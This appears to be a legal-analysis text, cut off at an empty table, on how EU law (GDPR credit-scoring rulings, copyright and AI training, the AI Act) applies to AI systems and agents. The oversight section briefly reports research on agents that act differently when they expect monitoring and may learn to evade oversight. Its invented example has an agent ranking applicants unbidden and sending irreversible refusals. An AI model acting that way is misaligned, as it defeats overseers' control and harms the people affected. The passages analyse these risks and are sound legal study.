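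For the AI Act, this favours a broad reading of the definition of an AI system, which refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and names no particular technique. It also favours a narrow reading of exemptions, such as the one for systems developed solely for scientific research. It is harder to predict how courts will read the specific duties. Many depend on a particular event, such as the supply of a model to a customer, and a company can argue from *Lindqvist* that the legislature did not have its situation in mind and that the authority's reading would cover far more than the provision was designed to handle.

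## Credit scores and chatbots: older EU laws applied to AI

The first EU judgments and opinions about AI came under laws that do not mention it. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which restricts automated decisions about people. Another is the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market, which lets anyone copy texts for computer analysis, within limits. The AI Act has so far reached the Court of Justice only through a few questions from national judges, most of them premature.

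### When a score is a decision

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA had sent it unfavourable information about her. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely a person is to repay a debt, on the assumption that they will behave as people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

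Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article is easy to apply when one company both processes the data and makes the decision, as when an online shop's software rejects a customer. But in OQ's case, SCHUFA processed the data and a separate lender refused the loan.

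The Court ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, that the score could itself be the decision. The ruling, which followed the Advocate General's opinion, was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judges began with the article's wording, which they divided into three conditions.

The article applies only if there is a "decision", which the GDPR does not define. The Court reasoned that the article covers more than acts with legal effects, since it also mentions acts that affect a person in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 adds that a decision "may include a measure", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that a decision could include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. This is the weakest step, because the recital's example is a refusal, and it was the lender,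 not SCHUFA, that refused the credit.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. The judges dealt with this condition in one paragraph, because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the GDPR's term for the automated evaluation of a person. The condition now applies to the calculation of the score, so a lender can't remove the score from Article 22's scope merely by having an employee sign the refusal.

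The remaining condition is a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court relied on a finding by the Wiesbaden judges that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The score itself therefore affects the applicant significantly.

### Circumvention and the gap in protection

The Court turned to purpose only after this, and said it corroborated the result. Article 22 is meant to protect people against the particular risks of automated processing, including errors and discrimination. It therefore allows automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Reading "decision" broadly strengthens that protection.

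This kind of argument can be made in almost any data protection case, but two further points made it much stronger. The first was the risk of circumvention. If the score were only a preparatory act and the lender's refusal the sole decision, the restrictions of Article 22 would not apply to scoring whenever one company calculated the score and another decided whether to lend.

The other point was that the narrow reading would leave a gap in legal protection, which the Wiesbaden court had described in its reference. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision may obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". On the narrow reading, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information because it had not decided anything. The lender might owe it, but lenders generally do not have it.

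That is close to the weak version of the effectiveness principle, which requires less trust in the judge than the claim that more protection is always better. But the Court may not fill a gap merely because one exists. In *F.O.*, the bus driver's case, the text did not allow it to. The term "decision", by contrast, was undefined, and the recital broadened its meaning a little.

The order of the Court's reasoning may understate the role of purpose. The Wiesbaden judges had based their doubts mainly on the objectives of Article 22 and the guarantees in the GDPR. The Court reached the same result but put the wording first. Without the gap, though, most readers would probably have said that the lender made the decision.

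The Court read the "right" in Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so an agency whose scores count as decisions needs one of the article's three permitted grounds. Germany's statute on scoring regulated the use of scores but not their calculation, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with the GDPR. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the national judges still had to establish whether the score had been decisive for OQ's loan, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA met the GDPR's other requirements.

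The test also makes a company's duties depend on what its customers do. A credit score counts as a decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it, but may not if the bank treats it as a minor factor among many. SCHUFA may not know how much weight a particular bank gives the score, and the judgment sets no threshold. The reasoning extends easily to other suppliers, such as a firm that ranks job applicants for employers who almost never interview anyone below a certain rank.

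### What the person may ask for

In *SCHUFA*, the Court settled who owes the explanation, and fourteen months later it described what the explanation must contain. In the later case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a contract to a customer, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost her 10 euros a month, and her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She wanted to know how a good score had led to a refusal.

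In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court interpreted the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The language versions of the GDPR differ slightly, with the French text promising *utiles*, or useful, information. The judges treated the versions as complementary and looked for the purpose of the right. People subject to an automated decision may express their point of view and contest the result, which is hard to do without knowing how it was reached. The explanation must therefore enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-203/22* (2025).

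MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings* (2025) summarised the ruling as requiring the company to describe the "procedure and principles" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula is not enough, because hardly any customer could use it. Saying how far the result would have changed if the person's data had been different may help more. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. SCHUFA had made that judgment itself when it refused to give OQ the factors and their weights.

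The Court derived this standard from the purpose of the explanation, so courts can apply it whatever technique a company uses, though some companies may struggle to meet it. An agency with a traditional scoring formula can look up the weight of each factor. The developer of a large neural network often can't explain why it rated one applicant below another, and an explanation generated by the model may not match the calculation behind the result. The developer could still test how the output changes when the applicant's income or address is altered. It is unclear whether the Court would accept this, but a company would have difficulty arguing that its system's complexity excuses it from explaining anything.

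### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The first case about generative AI to reach the Court concerns copyright law. Like Company, a Hungarian business, runs free, ad-supported web portals. In July 2023 one of them reported that Kozsó, a Hungarian singer, dreamed of bringing freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary of the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the answer described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and mentioned criticism of the plan. None of this was in the article. The answer also gave the pool's volume as 1,000 cubic metres, which does not match those dimensions.

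Gemini can produce such answers about recent events through retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web, fetches relevant pages and uses them to write its reply. This happens after training, when a developer runs large amounts of text through a model to teach it language.

Like Company sued in Budapest over both stages. It relied not on copyright in the articles but on a separate right that Article 15(1) of the 2019 directive gives press publishers, covering "the online use of their press publications" by providers of online services. According to *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026), Google replied that the chatbot's output neither reproduced the articles nor made them available to the public. In case there was any reproduction, Google also relied on exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining.

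The Hungarian court referred four questions in April 2025, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The March 2026 hearing lasted six hours, according to the EU IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules music sampling and pastiche* (2026). Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who had urged an updated reading of "lending" in the e-book case, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

### Training and the exception for text and data mining

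Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the Court not to answer the questions about training because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also thought that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the publishers' right does not cover it. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had similarly said that the case concerned the use of models, and had argued that the Court should decide how the exception applies to training in a dispute that involves training.

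SCHUFA had made a similar argument, saying that OQ's case no longer needed an answer because it had already deleted her score. The argument failed because the Court presumes that a national judge's questions are relevant unless they are obviously unrelated to the dispute or hypothetical. Szpunar thinks the training questions are hypothetical, but he answered them in case the Court disagreed. He warned that on such matters he would sometimes express "a provisional view only" and might refine it later.

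Szpunar concludes that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. Article 4 of the directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for such mining, unless the rightholder has reserved that use. He reached this result through a "textual, contextual and purposive interpretation", which is the same method as the *Merck* formula.

The text favours him. The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, which "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations". During training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers until the model predicts the next piece of text well, and those numbers come to record statistical patterns in the training material. The words "any" and "not limited to" leave room for methods that nobody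 had in mind in 2019.

Context now also supports reading Article 4 of the copyright directive to cover the building of AI models. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting the reservations that rightholders make under Article 4, which would be a strange duty if that article had nothing to do with building such models. A later regulation cannot show what the legislature meant in 2019, but under *CILFIT* judges read EU law as it now stands, which includes the AI Act. The directive's purpose supports the same reading, since its recitals mention mining for "the development of new applications or technologies" and call for copyright legislation that will not restrict technological progress.

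The technology site KIberblick reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) that, even under Szpunar's reading, developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or get around technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. For online material, the directive expects rightholders to opt out by machine-readable means. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may collect from a website. He would even accept a sentence in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. This reading is dynamic, because few programs could have interpreted such a sentence in 2019, and it helps publishers.

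Critics think the legislature had something else in mind. A paper from France's Assemblée nationale argues that the directive is not adapted to how AI training uses data, and that training falls outside the exception. This view is reasonable, since the Commission's original 2016 proposal contained an exception only for research organisations, and the usual examples of mining were systems that look for connections in large collections of documents. Those systems produce information about the texts, whereas a language model can write new texts that compete with them, which is a different economic activity even if the computation looks similar.

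OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable news stories, two months before the EU adopted the directive, but few legislators can have expected where that would lead. The drafters' ignorance counted against a wide reading in *Lindqvist* and against an exclusion in the e-book case, and the directive's silence about generative AI fits either precedent. The e-book case is the better comparison because the directive's definition is broad and its opt-out leaves rightholders some protection when the exception grows. However, the opt-out does little for an author whose work a developer copied before the author knew to object.

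The critics have a stronger argument in the three-step test, which limits exceptions in EU copyright law. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a doctrinal analysis of the Hungarian reference, argues that generative uses are incompatible with the test, partly because a model's output may substitute for the original. Szpunar examined all three steps and found that none required a narrower reading.

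A court can address part of the concern about substitutes by examining the output separately, as Szpunar did with Gemini's answers. This does not help illustrators or translators who lose work to a model whose output reproduces no recognisable part of their work. Copyright law has never protected them against such competition, though courts have also never had to consider a competitor trained on copies of their work.

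National law has begun to diverge. In September 2025 Italy permitted text and data mining "through artificial intelligence models and systems, including generative AI" under its existing exceptions, as the consumer organisation Euroconsumers (2026) explained in a submission to the Commission. Two months later, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, a Munich court accepted that the exception covers the copying needed to assemble training data, but held that it does not cover song lyrics that a model has memorised and can reproduce. Neither the Italian statute nor the Munich judgment binds the Court of Justice.

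### Live retrieval of news

Szpunar reached a different result on Gemini's answers. He reasoned that a chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question is using a press publication online, so the publishers' right applies. But he limited the right by its purpose. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the right protects the investment in producing a publication and does not give publishers a monopoly over the news. A chatbot may therefore repeat the facts in an article, and the publisher can object only to the reuse of the article's form of expression.

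Szpunar sees a relevant reproduction in two situations. The first is when the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall or a block on scraping. The second is when the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably and fully that a user no longer needs to open the original. If this happens systematically when users ask about the publisher's articles, the chatbot also makes them available to the public.

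The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model or if the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. Paraphrasing alone does not make an answer lawful, according to Rijo. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to their use by chatbots.

Like Company would probably gain nothing from this test. Szpunar thought the company's one example did not appear to pass, which is understandable because so much of the chatbot's answer was invented.

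Szpunar asks whether the reader still has a reason to visit the publisher's site. He compared functions in much the same way in his e-book opinion, where he asked what a borrower wants from a book. The question suits the aim of protecting investment, but it is hard to answer in advance. Many readers need only the main fact of a news story, and they may stop visiting the site even if the chatbot uses none of the publisher's phrasing. A publisher funded by advertising loses the same revenue whether or not the answer borrowed its expression, but under Szpunar's test it has a claim only if the answer did.

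Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the opinion's factual basis. He counts 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source, and says that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain, which is the central premise. If publishers can't refuse Google without losing their place in its search results, a right to refuse brings them little money. Purposive reasoning often needs such premises, because a judge who chooses the reading that best serves an aim has to predict the effects of each reading. A preliminary reference is a poor setting for testing these predictions, since the Court hears no economic witnesses and takes the facts from the national judge.

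The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not ruled by late November 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation. If the Court follows Szpunar on admissibility, it will not rule on training, and developers and authors will have only his provisional view until another national court sends a suitable case.

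### The first references on the AI Act

Two references that invoke the AI Act itself, C-806/24 and C-245/25, reached the Court before it heard *Like Company*. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified them as the first cases before any EU court to rely on the Act's substantive provisions. Both concern Article 86, and Smith concluded in May 2026 that neither could yet succeed on that basis and that timing was only one of the problems.

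Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. As adopted, the Act was to apply generally from 2 August 2026, after both references had arrived. Such a new rule does not normally govern decisions made before it applied, and a purposive reading can't easily change that, because the legislature chose the date expressly.

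Article 86 also covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not automated decisions in general. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR gives anyone subject to a solely automated decision a right to an extensive explanation, so Article 86 matters mainly when a human decides with the help of a system. *SCHUFA* reduced the number of such cases by treating a score as a solely automated decision when the human at the bank nearly always follows it.

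If the Court does comment on Article 86, it could usefully explain how the two rights fit together. It might also address a problem that *SCHUFA* highlights. Article 86 refers to a decision taken "by the deployer". If an agency runs a scoring system and a bank only buys the score, the agency is arguably the deployer but the bank takes the decision, so on a literal reading the customer has no right against either of them. A judge could close this gap by holding, as in *SCHUFA*, that the agency's score is itself a decision. This would be harder to argue here because Article 86, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, distinguishes the decision from the system's output. The Court needs to answer only what the national dispute requires, so it may resolve both references under other laws without addressing Article 86.

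In January 2026, a Bulgarian court asked whether software that simulates road accidents is a "high-risk AI system". That depends first on whether the software is an AI system at all. The AI Act's definition requires a system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that uses formulas entered by its programmers to calculate the path of two cars from their mass, speed and braking distance looks like ordinary software. If it has learned from data on past crashes how to estimate a missing speed, it is much closer to the definition.

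An AI system is high-risk only if its intended use falls within the Act's categories. For accident simulation, the nearest entries in Annex III concern the administration of justice and law enforcement. One covers systems meant for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. Another covers systems that police or prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. An expert whom a judge appoints to reconstruct a collision may be acting on the judge's behalf, but the provider may have sold the program for use by insurers and engineers. In that case, the high-risk label is harder to justify, because classification depends on the use the provider intended. The Act's purpose supports the label, because an opaque error in a reconstruction can lead to a wrongful conviction whoever the software was made for.

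An answer could help distinguish AI from conventional software, a distinction that affects every part of the Act. But the Act's duties for such systems did not yet apply in January 2026, so the Court might find the question hypothetical, as Szpunar did with the questions on training. A high-risk classification also would not settle whether the Bulgarian judge should believe the simulation, because the Act contains no general rule on the admissibility or weight of evidence. National procedural law still governs both.

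## AI agents under an Act written before them

An AI agent uses software tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The EU adopted the AI Act before agents came into wide use, and the Act has no rules written for them and does not use the term. Anyone applying it to agents therefore has to work with general terms such as "AI system", "provider" and "intended purpose".

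An invented example helps test those terms. A furniture importer with 80 employees subscribes to a general office agent. The vendor built the agent on another company's language model and advertises it for "everyday office work". The importer gives the agent access to its email, files and payment system, and for some months the agent answers suppliers and pays small invoices. Then the importer advertises for a warehouse manager. The office manager tells the agent to deal with the applications, and it ranks 300 applicants, invites five to interviews and sends the rest a rejection.

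Here nobody sold or bought a recruitment tool. If the vendor had sold one, there would be little to argue about. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that screens CVs as high-risk, which brings the Act's full set of product requirements.

### Is the agent an "AI system"?

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that runs on a machine, works with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness" once in use. The system also infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its physical or virtual surroundings.

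The office agent easily meets the condition on autonomy, since Recital 12 requires only some independence from human involvement. *How to define an AI System under the AI Act*, a guide from CEDPO, a confederation of data protection associations, gives ChatGPT as an example of autonomy, although a person has to type each request. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may", and an agent that remembers earlier tasks has it anyway.

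Inference is harder to define. In the Commission's guidelines on the definition, the criterion is the ability to create output without being bound solely by human-defined rules, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, find the criterion vague and ambiguous when they apply it to real examples. This vagueness matters for borderline software such as the Bulgarian accident simulator. An agent built on a language model is not a borderline case, because the model learned from data how to produce its output.

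The remaining doubt is whether the definition covers actions. Its examples of outputs are "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and a bank transfer is not obviously any of these. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in September 2025 how the Act would regulate agents, as Bertuzzi reported in *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* (2025). By early November Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, had replied with "preliminary observations" that left it unclear whether agents always qualify as AI systems, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025). Lagodinsky asked for clarification, warning that the definition might not capture what agents do on their own.

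Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue from the Act's wording that an agent's actions count as outputs. The words "such as" make the list of outputs open, and every action an agent takes starts as text or numbers that its model produces. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about gene editing when it held that a list beginning with "inter alia" did not exclude unlisted techniques. The definition also refers to influence on virtual environments, which clearly includes making a payment.

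The European Commission has since taken the same view. In an undated answer on its help site, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it calls the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents" but adds that its views are "only preliminary at this stage". Virkkunen has described agents as having "mainly" elements of general-purpose AI systems, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. The Act uses that term for a system that is built on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. The label depends on what the agent can do, so it would still apply if an importer used the agent only for invoices. But as Hacker and Holweg point out, the label itself adds hardly any duties. The special duties for general-purpose models fall on the company that developed the language model.

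Nannini and colleagues think the definition is deliberately broad, and that the legislature described functions rather than architectures so it would not have to update the text for each new design. They are persuasive on this point. The agent fits the definition under the ordinary meaning of its words, and a judge would need the Act's purpose only to confirm that reading. However, most of the Act's demanding duties depend on whether the agent is also high-risk.

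### Intended purpose when the user sets the task

One entry in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers systems "intended to be used" for recruitment, in particular to filter applications and evaluate candidates. Under Article 3(12), however, the intended purpose depends on the provider's documents and sales material, which do not include the office manager's instructions to the agent.

Hacker and Holweg conclude that an agent is high-risk only if its provider aimed it specifically at a high-risk use, so a general purpose is not enough. Their best argument comes from Article 25(1)(c), which covers someone who repurposes a system "which has not been classified as high-risk", including a general-purpose one, for a high-risk use. The rule would be pointless if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start.

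The European Commission has proposed a stricter default in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently restrict what it is for or rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes what it excludes. An agent sold for "everyday office work", with no consistent exclusion of hiring, would therefore be high-risk before the importer advertised its vacancy. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says the draft's principles significantly broaden the high-risk rules in some cases. The guidelines will not bind the courts. The Commission has promised a final version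 by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*.

Much of this is ordinary interpretation. Under Article 3(12), sales material helps define a system's intended purpose. Sorting job applications is everyday office work in many companies, so a vendor that advertises help with all such work has arguably specified this use. Article 25(1)(c) would still apply to agents whose vendors had clearly excluded hiring, so the argument from that provision does not defeat the Commission's reading.

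The argument is weakest where it relies on foreseeability. The Act has a separate concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose, and Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft also distinguishes the two. That distinction would lose much of its value if a vendor's silence about a foreseeable use counted as intending it. Article 5 also counts against this reading, because it bans the use of certain systems whatever their makers had planned, which shows that the drafters knew how to regulate actual use when they wanted to.

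Older product law also favours the provider's stated purpose. Hacker and Holweg recount that the Court of Justice, applying the former Medical Devices Directive, held that the manufacturer's intention decides whether something is a medical device. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the same rule, but only if the stated purpose is unambiguous and not arbitrary. These cases would let a judge ignore a sham disclaimer. They give less support for treating a provider's silence as a purpose, which would come close to making new law.

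If the agent is high-risk, the importer cannot change that by having the office manager approve the shortlist. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that, under the draft, human involvement has no effect on classification. A recruitment tool is high-risk if it materially influences the decision, according to Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026). The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, which might include moving applications into a folder. But the exemption does not cover profiling, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and an agent that ranks people by experience and skills is profiling them.

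None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In 2026 the legislature amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards were late. The rules for Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Parliament's research service updated that timeline in October 2026.

Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Hacker and Holweg think an email from an agent does not count, because its recipient is not interacting with the system. That suits a one-off refusal, but if a rejected applicant writes back to ask why and the agent answers within seconds, several times over, the exchange resembles a chat and the purpose of the duty applies equally. The word "directly" leaves room for covering such an exchange.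 The Commission published guidance on these transparency duties on 20 July 2026, as Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. The guidance includes agents among its examples, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*.

### When the user becomes the provider

Initially, the vendor is the agent's provider and the importer is its deployer. Suppose the vendor had excluded recruitment as a use in every document, so that the agent was not high-risk when the importer subscribed. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer that modifies the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider.

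This rule could never apply if read with the definition in Article 3(12), because the importer cannot rewrite the vendor's documents. A judge would therefore have to read the rule so that the deployer's purpose replaces the provider's, as Hacker and Holweg do. It takes only the weak version of the effectiveness principle to justify this reading. Without this reading, nobody would owe the applicants the safeguards for high-risk systems, which would leave a gap in protection like the one in *SCHUFA*.

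The case is harder if nobody chose the new use. The office manager may have told the agent only to keep the inbox under control, and the agent may have ranked the applicants without being told to. Article 25 covers a change of purpose only if a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party makes it, and the agent is none of these. A judge could reasonably find that a company modifies the purpose when it discovers the ranking and lets it continue. If the company neither ordered the ranking nor could have noticed it, the company has done nothing that the word "modify" could describe. Treating it as a provider anyway would impose strict responsibility, which the legislature could have chosen but did not write into the Act.

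Becoming a provider would be a heavy burden for a furniture importer. It would have to run a risk-management system, show that the training data were suitable, draw up technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the Act's requirements. The vendor and the model's developer hold most of the information it needs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the Digital Omnibus partly addressed this lack of information by amending Article 25(2). The original provider must now supply documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

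The Commission's draft guidelines make this worse. A vendor that carefully excludes hiring in all its material avoids both high-risk classification and the duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. The customer, the smallest company in the chain, is then left with duties it probably cannot meet. In practice it has to stop using the agent for hiring, which protects applicants but does little for the Act's other aim of encouraging the uptake of AI.

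Hacker and Holweg want the duty to cooperate to cover the developers of general-purpose models as well. They report that an earlier version did so and that the negotiators removed that coverage. A court could hardly restore it, because in *Constantin Film Verleih* the Court relied on similar drafting history to reject a wider reading, and the history here is even clearer.

Hacker and Holweg extend this argument to products that already have their own safety laws. Suppose the customer is a clinic, and a doctor uses the office agent to diagnose patients. Under Article 6(1), AI that is a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. But under device law the manufacturer's purpose is what counts, and the vendor had no medical purpose. Hacker and Holweg argue that Article 25 should prevail because it is the more specific rule, so the doctor's purpose should count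 here too. Otherwise, they argue, patients would lose protection where they need it most.

Hacker and Holweg's aim is sensible, but the text weighs against their reading. Article 25(1)(c) applies only if the system becomes high-risk "in accordance with Article 6", which includes that article's reference to device law. The effectiveness principle gives their reading little support, since the provision would still cover many cases under Annex III. They would also prefer an amendment, which is the safer course.

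### New tools and gradual change

A vendor might instead accept that its agent is high-risk and have it assessed for recruitment. Later changes to the agent may then count as a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. A deployer that makes such a change becomes the provider.

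Suppose the importer connects the agent to a service that searches applicants' social media accounts. If the vendor assessed the agent only on CVs, the definition probably fits, because the new material may make the rankings less accurate or more discriminatory. Connecting a second calendar would not affect anything the assessment covered.

A purposive reading would treat a change as foreseen only if the provider examined its effects. Otherwise, a provider could apparently avoid the definition by writing an assessment that foresees "connection to any third-party tool". This reading is ordinary interpretation, because the definition refers to what the provider foresaw in the conformity assessment, and a change whose effects nobody checked was not part of that assessment.

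An agent can also change without being given a new tool. For example, it may remember whom the office manager hired over the past year and begin to prefer applicants who live nearby. Article 3(23) does not specify who must cause a change, but Article 25 makes a deployer the provider only if the deployer made the change, so responsibility for gradual drift would normally stay with the vendor. The Act excuses changes in systems that keep learning if the provider determined them in advance and documented them, but few vendors could document in advance what an agent will learn from a particular office.

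Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, a court has no gap to fill, because the Act covers such agents and forbids their sale until the drift can be traced. A judge who found this too harsh would need an argument from the Act's purpose for relaxing the requirements, and the aim of supporting innovation is a weak basis for one.

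Connecting a new tool to an agent does not change the weights of the language model inside it, and Hacker and Holweg read the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models as excluding tool use and prompting from the changes that make someone a new model provider. Retraining the model can make someone a new provider, roughly when it takes at least a third of the computing power used for the original training.

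### Oversight of an agent faster than its supervisor

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how the system operates.

The office agent sent 295 refusals in a few minutes. A stop button was on the screen the whole time, but by the time the office manager looked at the log, all the refusals had been sent. In Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and her co-authors raise this problem for agents that take irreversible actions at superhuman speed. Hacker and Holweg likewise doubt that a person can follow an agent in real time when it works on several tasks at once.

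The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to the system's autonomy. A literal reader could accept the button as sufficient, but oversight that begins after the refusals have gone out does not achieve that aim. A court could therefore require the vendor to build in a delay, or to hold refusals in a queue for someone to inspect. The court would be interpreting the Act, because it would be giving a meaning to "effectively", a word the legislature chose.

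Article 14 also limits how much human oversight a court can read into the Act. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Because the legislature required human confirmation there and not elsewhere, a court cannot easily require it for every step a high-risk agent takes. Such a rule would also remove most of the autonomy that is part of the Act's definition of an AI system.

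Hacker and Holweg propose a mandatory protocol for agents in high-risk settings, with minimum intervals between reviews, a defined scope for each review and written records of the results. They ask for new rules or official guidance to establish it. A judge can decide that the supervision of a particular agent was ineffective, but Article 14 gives the judge no basis for choosing between hourly and daily reviews.

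A person may also watch an agent and still learn little. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which agents seemed to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently otherwise. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, may teach agents to evade oversight. If that happens, the delay and the queue would satisfy a court even though the reviewers were approving misleading summaries. Technical experts would then have to judge whether oversight was effective, and the wording of Article 14 would hardly affect their answer.

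### Several agents, one decision

The office agent could delegate some of the work to other agents. One might extract dates and qualifications from the CVs, another might search the web for the applicants' names, and a third might score each applicant. Each of these agents, on its own, might look harmless or be hard to classify.

The Act has no rule for counting AI systems. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* suggests that an agent and its helpers may be one system or several, depending on whether the helpers reach the market independently or work only as internal components. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, components whose outputs jointly influence a decision are instead classified together as one system. Hogan Lovells says this is meant to prevent circumvention. The firm sees some room to exclude strictly procedural or preparatory functions, and the agent that extracts dates might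 qualify.

Treating the parts as one "system" is a modest purposive reading when a single vendor designed and sold them all. In ordinary language a system can have several parts, and a vendor should not be able to avoid the high-risk rules by splitting its software into three. The Court gave a similar reason in *SCHUFA* for looking at the score as well as the bank's refusal.

The agents may also come from different vendors, with the office agent choosing among them as it works. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons thinks the draft ensures that classification will reflect the combined effect of the system as deployed. But classification does not settle who has to comply. Nobody placed this combination on the market, and no vendor wrote instructions for it. The importer put it to use, but a provider must also have developed the system or had someone develop it, and the importer did not know the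 combination existed. If a court chose the importer merely because somebody had to be responsible, it would be creating a liability rule for chains of agents that the Act does not contain.

### Where interpretation stops helping

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems, but they argue that the resulting duties are a poor fit for agents, and they examine five challenges that show this. The examples in the table apply their findings to the importer's agent.

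| Challenge | What Gardhouse and colleagues find | Example |
|---|---|---|
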